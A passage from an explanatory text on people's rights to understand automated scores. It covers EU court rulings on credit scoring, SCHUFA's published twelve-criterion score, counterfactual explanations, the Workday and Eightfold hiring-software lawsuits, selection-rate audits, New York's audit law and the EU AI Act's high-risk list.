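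The woman, called CK in the court papers, complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had scored her. The company challenged the order in court, claiming that its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It still told her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that she already knew enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, what she was entitled to know. The CJEU answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after the 2019 ruling.

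### When a score counts as a decision

CK's rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU reads this as a ban with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Even then, the person must be able to bring in a human, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people see the data a company holds about them. If the company makes automated decisions that Article 22 covers, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

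A credit agency could escape most of these duties by arguing that it only supplies numbers and that other companies make the decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, made this argument. A bank had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the list of factors and their weights as a trade secret.

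In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument. The referring German court had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it in this way. Otherwise nobody would have to give an explanation, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the bank could say that it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

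The ruling depends on the finding about how banks behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. Jäger (2026) notes in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* that some banks have their own criteria and also look at income and spending. An agency could therefore argue that its score was only one factor among several, as Houston's school district did about its teacher scores. An applicant can hardly disprove this from outside, but a court or a data protection authority could do so by checking how many applicants with low scores got the loan anyway.

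The ruling also put the legality of SCHUFA's business in doubt, because scoring that counts as an automated decision is legal only under one of the three exceptions. Germany had a law on credit scores, but the German court doubted it was enough, because it regulated how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them.

### What the company must explain

The GDPR's phrase "meaningful information" is vague, and its translations differ. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use a word that means "useful", the Romanian version one that means "relevant" and the Spanish version one that means "significant". In CK's case the CJEU treated these meanings as complementary and concluded that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of the result it produced for her. Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that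 she could understand which of her data it had used and how.

The explanation also has to be concise and easy to understand, so sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. Sending the digit network's 13,002 weights, for example, would not meet this requirement.

Complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining its system either. A lender that uses a points table can comply easily, but one that uses a large neural network may have to choose between risking a misleading post-hoc explanation and switching to a simpler model, as Rudin recommends for courts. The ruling makes complex models legally riskier for lenders but doesn't ban them.

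Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that such a blanket rule conflicts with the GDPR. A company that wants to keep something secret must now show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. In Wisconsin, by contrast, Northpointe did not disclose its weights even to the judges who ruled on its program.

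The CJEU gave CK less than the Vienna court's expert had recommended. He thought she should get:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she had received for each factor
- the ranges within which that value would have stayed the same
- other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule

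The expert wanted CK to be able to check Dun & Bradstreet's account, which she had good reason to distrust. The CJEU said that if the real result differed from the one she had received, the company must explain the difference. But a plain-language explanation is hard to verify, because a company can write a clear and convincing letter that doesn't match what its software did. An expert can check a formula, even one that most people can't read, by running it on the person's data and seeing whether the result matches. CK needed an explanation she could understand and a way for somebody to check it. Under the ruling, an authority or a court, which can see the secret material, may have to do the checking.

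### "You would have been accepted if..."

The CJEU suggested that a company might explain a score by telling people how much a change in their data would have altered the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law, calls this a good method and cites a 2018 article by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who proposed it to explain automated decisions without revealing how the system works internally.

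Suppose a phone company calculates a score like this and accepts anyone who gets at least 20 points:

score = 6 × years with the same bank − 10 × credit checks in the past year − 15 if the applicant lives in a poor district

An applicant has been with her bank for six years, has had one credit check and lives in a poor district. Her score is 36 − 10 − 15 = 11, so the company refuses her. Each of the following changes would have been enough on its own:

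| Change | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | Refused |
| Eight years with the bank instead of six | 23 | Accepted |
| No credit check instead of one | 21 | Accepted |
| An address in another district | 26 | Accepted |

For a complicated model, a program can search for such changes automatically. Wachter and colleagues had it look for altered data x′ that make the following sum as small as possible:

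λ × (f(x′) − t)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f is the model, t is the score she needs, and d measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises large changes. The program raises the weight λ until the model's score for the altered data is close enough to t. It only needs to run the model many times, so it works even if nobody can interpret the model.

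Counterfactuals are easy to understand, and they can help people plan. But every row of the table is true, so the company can choose which one to send. If it writes, "We would have accepted you if you had been with your bank for eight years," the applicant won't learn that she lost 15 points because of her address. She might have objected to that, especially if most people in the district belong to an ethnic minority. The measure of distance also affects the choice, because somebody has to decide whether moving house is a bigger change than two more years with a bank.

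A counterfactual also relies on the rest of the file being correct. If the company has recorded the wrong district, she can't tell from the sentence about her bank, and would have to ask for her data under Article 15 to find the error. The sentence also doesn't guarantee the result it describes, because the company may have changed its formula by the time she has been with her bank for eight years.

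In the United States, by contrast, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant the specific main reasons, or that they can ask for them. As of 2026, saying that the applicant's score was too low is still not enough. The official commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and naming the factors with the largest shortfalls. The lender must give a main reason even if it looks odd, so the company in the example would have to mention the address if it was one. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, which avoids the argument SCHUFA had with OQ. But a lender may write "length of residence" without saying how long would have been enough. The European suggestion is more useful to someone who wants to be accepted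 next time, while the American rule makes it harder to hide an objectionable factor.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA went further than either of these rules requires. It holds data on about 68 million people in Germany, nearly every adult, and some 11,000 companies use its information. Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* reports that on 17 March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score that uses twelve criteria instead of about 250 data points. The new score replaces six industry-specific scores, which differed from the general score that SCHUFA used to show consumers. SCHUFA calls it the first completely transparent credit score in the world. SCHUFA says it made the change voluntarily, but Huertas reports that commentators think the two rulings left it little choice.

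Each criterion earns a certain number of points, and the total lies between 100 and 999. Suppose a 28-year-old moved to a new city for a job three months ago. She still has the current account with an overdraft that she opened ten years ago, and she got her first credit card four months ago. In the past year, a phone company and an online shop have each checked her credit, several months apart. She has always paid her bills and has never taken out a loan. With the ranges listed by Jäger and the steps published by SCHUFA, her score works out as follows:

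| Criterion | Possible points | Her situation | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | Ten years | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | Four months | 0 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | Three months | 0 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0–36 | None | 36 |
| Checks and new contracts for accounts and credit cards, past year | 0–117 | One | 82 |
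| Checks by companies other than banks, past year | 0–99 | Two | 71 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past year | 0–66 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan | 61 |
| Record on instalment loans | 0–19 | No loan | 9 |
| Mortgage or guarantee for one | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity checked | 0–38 | Yes | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | | **676** |

The top class starts at 776, according to Expatica, so she is 100 points short. She can work out her own counterfactuals, and SCHUFA can't choose which ones she sees. If she opens no accounts and causes no more credit checks for a year, the checks will drop out of the calculation and she will gain 35 + 28 = 63 points. Her longer time at the address will add at least 6 more, bringing her to at least 745, plus whatever she gains as the card gets older. If she had lived at the same address for twenty years, with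 nothing else changed, she would have 770 and still miss the top class.

The table also lets people see rules they might object to. Income and savings earn no points. A person with no bank contract gets 18 points for that criterion, while someone whose first contract is less than three months old gets none. SCHUFA explains that a person without an account can't overdraw it, but the rule means that opening a first account can lower a person's score. Nobody outside SCHUFA could have discussed this rule when it was one of 250 secret data points.

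SCHUFA's published scoring rules have at least one gap. SCHUFA says that a credit check by a debt collector lowers the score for twelve months, but its explanation of the criterion doesn't include the number of points. It also calculates no score for people with an unpaid default, and tells companies that ask about them only that they have at least one such default.

### Accuracy and the switch to the new score

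It is unclear whether the twelve criteria predict defaults as well as the old data did. Huertas reports that SCHUFA says the new score remains highly accurate and that its business customers' tests have confirmed this. This is the seller's account of its customers' results, and SCHUFA gives no error rates. Companies have been able to test the score since April 2025, so it should be possible to apply both scores to the same people, wait to see who defaults, and compare how well each score ranked them.

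SCHUFA says that 83% of people stay in the same class under the new score, while 9% move up and 8% move down, usually from "excellent" to "good". Even 8% is a lot of people when the company holds data on 68 million. The figures show that the two scores mostly agree, but both could be wrong about the same people.

If an independent test confirmed SCHUFA's claim, it would be strong evidence for Rudin's view that simple models can often replace opaque ones. If the new score were less accurate, lenders might compensate in ways that applicants can't see. Huertas advises lenders to check whether they need additional data or their own scoring models. If they added these, the published score would be only one part of an otherwise secret process.

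Most companies haven't switched to the new score yet. SCHUFA said that about 25% of the companies that had used the industry scores were using the new one, including 8 of its 100 largest customers. It expected this to rise to about 50%, including 25 of the largest 100, by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before they switch, so SCHUFA is letting companies use the old scores until the end of 2028.

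A consumer can therefore add up her points correctly and still not know the score that a lender used to reject her. Christine Steffen, an adviser at the consumer centre in North Rhine-Westphalia, told Jäger that the new system remains opaque in this respect. CK had the same problem when Dun & Bradstreet sent her a good score although the phone company had acted on a bad one. SCHUFA, however, has announced the transition and set an end date.

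### What people complained about

The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, reviewed complaints that people brought to its advice centres between March and May 2026. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) warns that advisers picked out especially striking cases, so the sample can't be used to judge how common such problems are. The cases still show what can go wrong for a person who has access to the published points.

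Many of the complaints came from people whose rating had dropped although nothing in their lives had changed. One man had more than €300,000 readily available and no debts, but scored only 695. Another said that his rating had gone up under the old system one day before it went down under the new one. SCHUFA replies that the old and new scores are not comparable, so a lower class doesn't mean that someone has become less reliable. That is a fair point about the scores, but it doesn't help people in the lower class if a lender treats them worse.

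Others objected to the criteria themselves. People who had switched banks or phone companies to save money were annoyed to lose points for it. SCHUFA now counts several checks within 28 days as one, so comparing offers lowers a score less than it used to. It also says it has cut the weight of credit checks from 40% in its old score for banks to around 20% (216 of the 999 points in the table). But each company decides whether to check a customer's credit, so two people who buy the same things can get different scores.

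One person asked what their flat had to do with their finances. SCHUFA answers such questions by saying that people who have moved recently are statistically more likely to get into payment difficulties. A 22-year-old complained that the score punished him for being young. Age is not a criterion, but the length of a bank contract is, and a 22-year-old cannot have had one for twenty years. SCHUFA told Jäger that two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 are rated "good" or "excellent" and that a score can improve quickly. Without the same figure for older people, we cannot tell how large the disadvantage is.

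Some people had trouble getting any useful answer. One man who had asked for information and a correction in early April had heard nothing by 3 May. Another wanted SCHUFA to correct its record of how long he had lived at his address. SCHUFA asked him for an official certificate, which he would have had to pay for, and didn't tell him where its information had come from.

### Why the points are not enough

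Publishing the points helps someone dispute a wrong address entry, but it doesn't correct the entry. If SCHUFA's file lists someone as having moved three months ago when he has lived at his address for ten years, he can see that the error lowers his score by 63 points. He still has to prove where he lives, and someone at SCHUFA has to change the entry. Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner with the wrong answer on his COMPAS form, couldn't show that the error mattered at all.

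In other cases the mistake is in another company's records. If a customer has paid an old bill but the creditor hasn't reported the payment, SCHUFA will treat the default as unpaid and calculate no score. The creditor is responsible for reporting it, so the customer has to persuade a company they may already have been in a dispute with. Once the payment is on record, the customer gets a score again, but with 100 points for payment defaults instead of 264. If the bill itself was wrong, the customer has to get the whole entry deleted to recover the other 164 points.

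Contesting a score is even harder for a person whose data are correct. One man asked SCHUFA to review his score and says he was told that it was right and could not be changed. Article 22 entitles people to human intervention, but an employee who adds up the same points will get the same total. The man with €300,000 needs someone who can consider his savings, which the formula ignores. A bank might do this if he shows it his statements, but a phone company that decides automatically on a small contract has little reason to.

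Publishing the points doesn't show whether they are justified, either. SCHUFA says its statistics support each criterion, but a consumer can't tell from the table why ten years at an address should be worth 63 points rather than 30. The right to an explanation that Kate Vredenburgh defends would also cover the reasons for these values.

Finally, the formula produces a score, but each company decides how to use it. The woman with 676 points doesn't know whether a particular company requires 650 or 700, or what else it considers. She can calculate that she would gain 63 points by waiting a year, but not whether that would get her the contract. To find out, she has to ask the company, and her right to an answer under Article 15 again depends on whether its decision was automated.

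Germany has passed a law on scoring, section 37a of its data protection act, which vzbv said would apply from November 2026. It sets requirements for transparency and for the data that scores may use. vzbv called it the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring in Germany, but asked whether it would cover every score that companies buy from outside, how consumers would find out what part a score played in a refusal, and what would happen in cases of hardship. People will still have to enforce their individual rights through the GDPR, as CK was still trying to do more than five years after she won in court.

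## Hiring software: applicants who cannot tell whether they were scored

CK, the Austrian woman who couldn't get a phone contract, at least knew that she had failed a credit check. A rejected job applicant usually gets a short email saying the employer chose other candidates, or hears nothing. They can't tell whether a recruiter read the application, whether software scored it first, or whether anyone looked at the score.

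Such an applicant may lack notice that software scored them, the score itself, or the reason for the score. A person can get one of these without another. A careers page that mentions AI gives a sort of notice without a score, and SCHUFA gave OQ her score without most of the reasons for it. Someone who has no notice is unlikely to ask for the score or the reason.

### A hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has a finance degree and suffers from anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software, and that all of them turned him down. He sent one application, to the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and got the rejection less than an hour later. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements, according to him, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

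In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its software discriminates by race, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin (2024) summarises his claims in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. His résumé lists his 1995 graduation from Morehouse, a historically Black college, so a program could pick up clues to his age and race. Some employers also had him take personality tests, and he says people with depression tend to do worse on them.

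Mobley's 100 rejections are a good reason to investigate the software, but they don't show that it was at fault. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, gives figures that the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness. In 2024, people sent more than 356 million applications through Workday's software, and employers made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. With so many applicants, some would have such a run by chance. One person's applications also aren't independent, because they contain much the same résumé, so long runs of rejections should be more common than this calculation suggests.

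### When a vendor counts as an employer

American laws against discrimination at work apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. Workday asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it only sells software, but Judge Lin refused in July 2024. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling does not establish what Workday's software did.

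Lin held that a vendor can be an employer's agent if the employer delegates a task that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She contrasted this with an employer who sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not responsible, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleges that Workday's software takes part in that decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

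Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who went to a historically Black college. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. So if vendors could not be agents, nobody would be liable. SCHUFA's argument that only the banks make decisions would have left a similar gap.

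Lin ruled that Workday is not an employment agency, because it doesn't find workers for employers, and she dismissed the claim that it had meant to discriminate. A claim of disparate impact remains. For this the plaintiffs must identify a specific practice and show that it causes a significant disadvantage for a protected group. They don't have to prove intent, and in principle they could succeed without anyone explaining how the software works, but they need to know what it did to a large number of people.

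### Finding out who was scored

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a joint lawsuit that people have to sign up for. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one of the features in dispute, Candidate Skills Match. The feature uses AI to extract skills from the job posting and the application, and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can switch it on or off.

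The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants meet that last condition if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and it went to the employer or led to an automatic rejection. A "low" match could qualify, but Lin left open whether a "good" one would. Workday objected that hundreds of millions of people might join, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Lin replied that people should not be kept from hearing about the case because the alleged discrimination was widespread.

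Applicants had no way of knowing whether they met this definition. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) set up a procedure to find out. Applicants listed every employer they had applied to through Workday, and an outside administrator then compared their answers with a list of employers that had used the AI features. People with a match could join, but the notice had to warn them that their names would go to those employers so that the lawyers could ask how the software had rated their applications. A 55-year-old still looking for work therefore had to let possible future employers know that she was suing over software they used in order to learn whether it had scored her.

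The order also requires the plaintiffs to eventually prove that Workday's AI did not recommend them, but the evidence has been hard to get. Workday confirmed in 2025 that, with a customer's consent, it can look up the Candidate Skills Match score an applicant received. But in May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to get the data from them on demand. The lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that some of these customers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

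### The rulings and filings of 2026

Workday has lost most of its attempts to narrow the case. In March 2026, HR Dive reports, Lin rejected its argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let the company appeal immediately.

In between, on 22 June, Lin ruled on an expanded complaint with three more named plaintiffs. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she allowed claims under California's discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the software from its headquarters there. She also allowed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer. Hughes argues that software can infer illness from clues such as medical leave. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim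 of discrimination against Asian Americans, but only because it was added without permission. For the same reason, she struck out a new argument that Workday is liable as an employer that uses the procedures on its own applicants.

In September the plaintiffs asked to represent classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. They allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, so that it learns to prefer people who resemble those already there. Workday disputes this, and told Fortune (2025) that its software only compares an applicant's qualifications with those the employer wants and has not been trained to use or identify race, age or disability. Even if that is true, the software could still have a disparate impact. For example, a program that reads résumés could infer age from graduation years, which Lin suggested using as a stand-in for age to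 work out whom to notify.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to reject the proposed classes and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday's main argument against the collective is that for the overwhelming majority of these people "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. It makes several other arguments:

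- Recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could only judge job by job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent.
- The three features in dispute come from two different companies, which trained them on different data, and each customer switches them on and configures them separately.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case don't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
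- The plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

The last of these shows that applicants can't infer from a rejection that software scored them. It doesn't rule out that the features made a difference, since most applications fail at every kind of employer. Testing whether they did would require comparing how older and younger applicants fared at each kind, and the data don't include applicants' ages.

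The main argument may also be correct for many of the 15,000. The administrator confirmed only that a person had applied to at least one employer that used an AI feature at some time since 2020, and the employer may have had the feature switched off for the job in question. But because Workday's customers hold the records, a lack of evidence that the AI scored someone is weak evidence that it didn't.

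When Workday opposed the collective in 2025, the plaintiffs argued in their *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Providing Notice of Collective Action* that neither the strength of the claim nor each person's qualifications was relevant to whether the members were in a similar position. They also called Workday's main piece of evidence "self-serving". Lin ruled for them, but the standard of proof was low at that stage, and she will now examine the evidence more strictly. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the members will have to sue individually, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Few people are likely to do that over a rating they have never seen.

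### A lawsuit about secrecy instead of bias

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik avoid many of these problems by suing over the secrecy. On 20 January 2026 they filed suit in California against Eightfold AI, whose software scores applicants from 0 to 5 for job fit. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) notes that the software also labels applicants, for example as a "team player" or an "introvert", before any human sees the application. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold compiled data about them without telling them or getting their consent, but not that the scores are biased.

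Their claim rests on the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, which also covers reports on a person's character and reputation that employers buy when hiring. Before getting such a report, an employer must tell the applicant that it may do so and get their written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must give them a copy, and they can dispute any errors. Kistler and Bhaumik argue that Eightfold's scores are reports of this kind. They call them "hidden credit reports", according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*. Kistler told the *New York Times* that because she gets no feedback, "I can't address the issues."

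The plaintiffs need to show only that Eightfold produced consumer reports without following the required procedures, as the National Law Review explains. They don't need the ages or races of millions of other applicants. Damages are $100 to $1,000 per wilful violation, which would be $100 million to $1 billion for a million applicants. Not knowing whether software scored him makes Mobley's case harder to prove, but the lack of notice is part of Kistler's case.

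Eightfold denies the allegations. In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that the FCRA doesn't apply to software that analyses information people provide for an employer's internal use. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports its argument that it is not a consumer reporting agency because employers build the software into their own systems. Much depends on whether Eightfold adds facts gathered elsewhere, as a credit agency does. If it only processes the employer's own files, it is closer to the maker of Lin's spreadsheet, at least for the purposes of this law.

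Even a complete victory for Kistler and Bhaumik would not entitle applicants to a reason for their rejection. They would get notice and a copy of the report, which would presumably include the score. But the FCRA notice that follows a rejection must state that the reporting agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. And American employers, unlike lenders, generally don't have to give reasons for a rejection.

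### Testing the results by group

An audit might protect applicants without anyone having to examine how the software works. The usual audit in hiring compares how often members of different groups are selected. Under guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

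Suppose a program selects 60 of 200 applicants from group A and 20 of 100 from group B. The selection rates are 30% and 20%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.67, which is below 0.8, so the program fails the test.

Comparing selection rates is especially useful in hiring because it doesn't require knowing how well each applicant would have done the job. ProPublica could check COMPAS scores against later arrests, but nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed, so there is no ground truth for most of the people the software assesses. However, selection rates don't show whether the software chose the right people. A program that selected applicants at random would also get a ratio close to 1.

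A low ratio doesn't show what caused the gap, either. The figures above could come from two employers that use the same program:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected |
|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Employer 2 | 12 of 120 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Both together | 60 of 200 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Each employer selects the same share of both groups. The gap arises because more of group B applied to the employer that rejects nearly everyone. Pooling can also hide a real disparity at one employer when another has the opposite disparity. This matters for Mobley's case, which involves hundreds of employers. Lin decided in 2025 that differences between employers do not rule out a common statistical test, but the test would have to account for who applied for which jobs.

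Group size also matters, but the ratio does not reflect it. With 200 and 100 applicants, a gap of ten percentage points or more would occur by chance about once in 15 times even if the program treated both groups alike. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, chance would almost never produce such a gap, but the ratio would still be 0.67. A program that selects 30% of 20,000 people in one group and 25% of 10,000 in another passes with a ratio of 0.83, although 500 more people in the second group would have been selected at the first group's rate.

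And like any average, the ratio can't tell a particular applicant whether the program misread her résumé.

Finally, an audit reassures outsiders only if they can see the results. Workday says publicly that it tests its AI for bias. When the plaintiffs asked for the test data, Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected it, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. For this reason, Maatman and colleagues recommend that other companies have lawyers direct their tests. That may be sensible for a company that expects to be sued, but it means the public will learn that a test took place without learning the results.

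Applicants also cannot count on the federal government to do the testing. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces discrimination laws, supported Mobley early in his case. But Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the commission's guidance on adverse impact has since disappeared from its website, and that in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

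### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the software within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit with the selection rates and ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. For software that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers must also tell applicants who live in the city that they will use the software, at least ten business days beforehand. Mills puts the fines at up to $1,500 per violation per day.

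The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the software, although it might be sued under other laws. The law also doesn't require tests by age or disability, so a published audit would not have helped the people who joined Mobley's collective. Applicants who receive only a general notice that an employer uses software don't learn how it scored them or why.

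Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that theirs doesn't influence decisions enough to be covered, a judgment the law in effect leaves to them. Outsiders can't tell these employers from ones that broke the law, which is why the researchers chose that title.

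The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Some complaints may not have reached it, because the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about such software. Even with a working helpline, complaints would be a poor way to find violations, because applicants who don't know that software scored them have no reason to complain about it.

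### What each kind of information would change

Notice would be the easiest to provide. An employer could add a sentence to the rejection email saying that software had rated the application and whether a person had read it. This reveals nothing about the formula, so it gives away no trade secret and doesn't help anyone game the system. It would also have spared Mobley's lawyers much of the work of finding out who belongs in the collective. (The EU's AI Act will require employers to tell applicants when they use such systems.)

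Seeing the score would help some applicants more than others. An accountant with twenty years' experience who learned that her match for an accounting job was "low" would suspect that the program had misread her résumé, and could ask a recruiter to look at it. An applicant who learned that she had scored 3.4 out of 5 would find it hard to tell whether the program had made a mistake.

A reason would be more useful, and for some software it may not be hard to give. If Candidate Skills Match works as Workday describes, it could list the skills it looked for and the ones it found. The accountant might then see that it had missed her tax qualification because she had put it in a table. Applicants would respond by filling their résumés with the right words, as website owners do for search engines, but an employer can check a claimed skill at an interview. The employer may have no such list to give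 if the software is a neural network that has learned from past hires which applicants to prefer.

Audits can also reveal bias that the reasons given to one applicant can't. Mobley could have received 100 truthful explanations, each naming a skill he lacked, and still not have known whether the software was rejecting older applicants more often than younger ones with the same skills. (Researchers test for this kind of bias in language models that screen résumés by changing only the details that indicate race or sex.) To find out, he would need the results of thousands of other applicants, and he wouldn't get those by being told that he was scored, what his score was, or the reason for it.

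## The EU AI Act: duties that depend on what a system is used for

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require employers to tell job applicants if new AI systems are used to rate them. The Act's duties depend mainly on what a system is for, and it sets no limit on how opaque a system may be. It imposes many duties for a model that scores loan applicants, but almost none for a much more complex neural network that sorts holiday photos.

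### The list of high-risk uses

The Act bans a few uses of AI and classes others as "high-risk", which means that they are legal under certain conditions. Annex III lists most of the high-risk uses in eight areas. The current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, contains 25 uses, and at least 14 of them involve selecting, assessing or ranking people:

| Area | Uses listed | Select, assess or rank people | Example |
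|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | 3 | 0 | Recognising faces at a distance |
| Critical infrastructure | 1 | 0 | Safety of the water supply |
| Education | 4 | 3 | Deciding who gets a university place |
| Employment | 2 | 2 | Filtering job applications |
| Essential services and benefits | 4 | 4 | Credit scores |
| Law enforcement | 5 | 3 | Risk of reoffending |
| Migration and borders | 4 | 2 | Examining asylum applications |
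| Justice and elections | 2 | 0 | Helping judges research the law |
| **Total** | **25** | **14** | |

Five more come close, because one sorts people by biometric traits, one reads their emotions, one detects cheating in exams and two test whether people are lying. In Europe, the list would cover software like Workday's. It would also cover teacher scores like Houston's, because it includes evaluating employees' performance.

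AI can also be high-risk when it is part of a product that an outside body must check before sale. Software that reads mammograms generally falls into this category because it is a medical device. It will have to meet the Act's requirements on testing and accuracy, but the Act's right to an explanation covers only uses listed in Annex III. If screening misses a woman's cancer, she will therefore have no right under the Act to be told what part the software played.

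The European Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the eight areas and only if they are at least as risky as those already on it. It has to consider, among other things, whether people can realistically opt out, how much power whoever uses the system has over them and how easily a bad outcome can be corrected. These criteria resemble Kate Vredenburgh's reasons for a right to explanation, and none of them concerns how well anyone understands the system.

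### Search engines and social media

The list includes neither web search nor social media feeds. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the systems that very large social media platforms use to recommend users' posts, but the final Act left them out. That proposal did not cover search engines. Large platforms and search engines have separate duties under the Digital Services Act. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the Commission supervises any AI built into these services, starting from the risk assessments that the Digital Services Act already requires.

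Leaving out search engines makes sense for most queries, because the engines rank pages and users can look elsewhere, but it makes less sense for people whose income depends on the ranking. In draft examples for employment, the European Commission classes a platform as high-risk if it ranks self-employed workers for customers, because the ranking affects the workers' livelihoods. The Act would protect a plumber at the bottom of such a list but not one whose website is on Google's fourth page, although both may lose the same customers.

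The list is unlikely to grow soon. The Commission reviewed it in May 2026 and found no immediate need for changes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### The exemption for minor tasks

Some software used in these areas does only clerical work. Article 6(3) exempts a system if it does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents
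- improves something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a text
- compares finished decisions with earlier ones, for example to find inconsistent grading by a teacher
- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files

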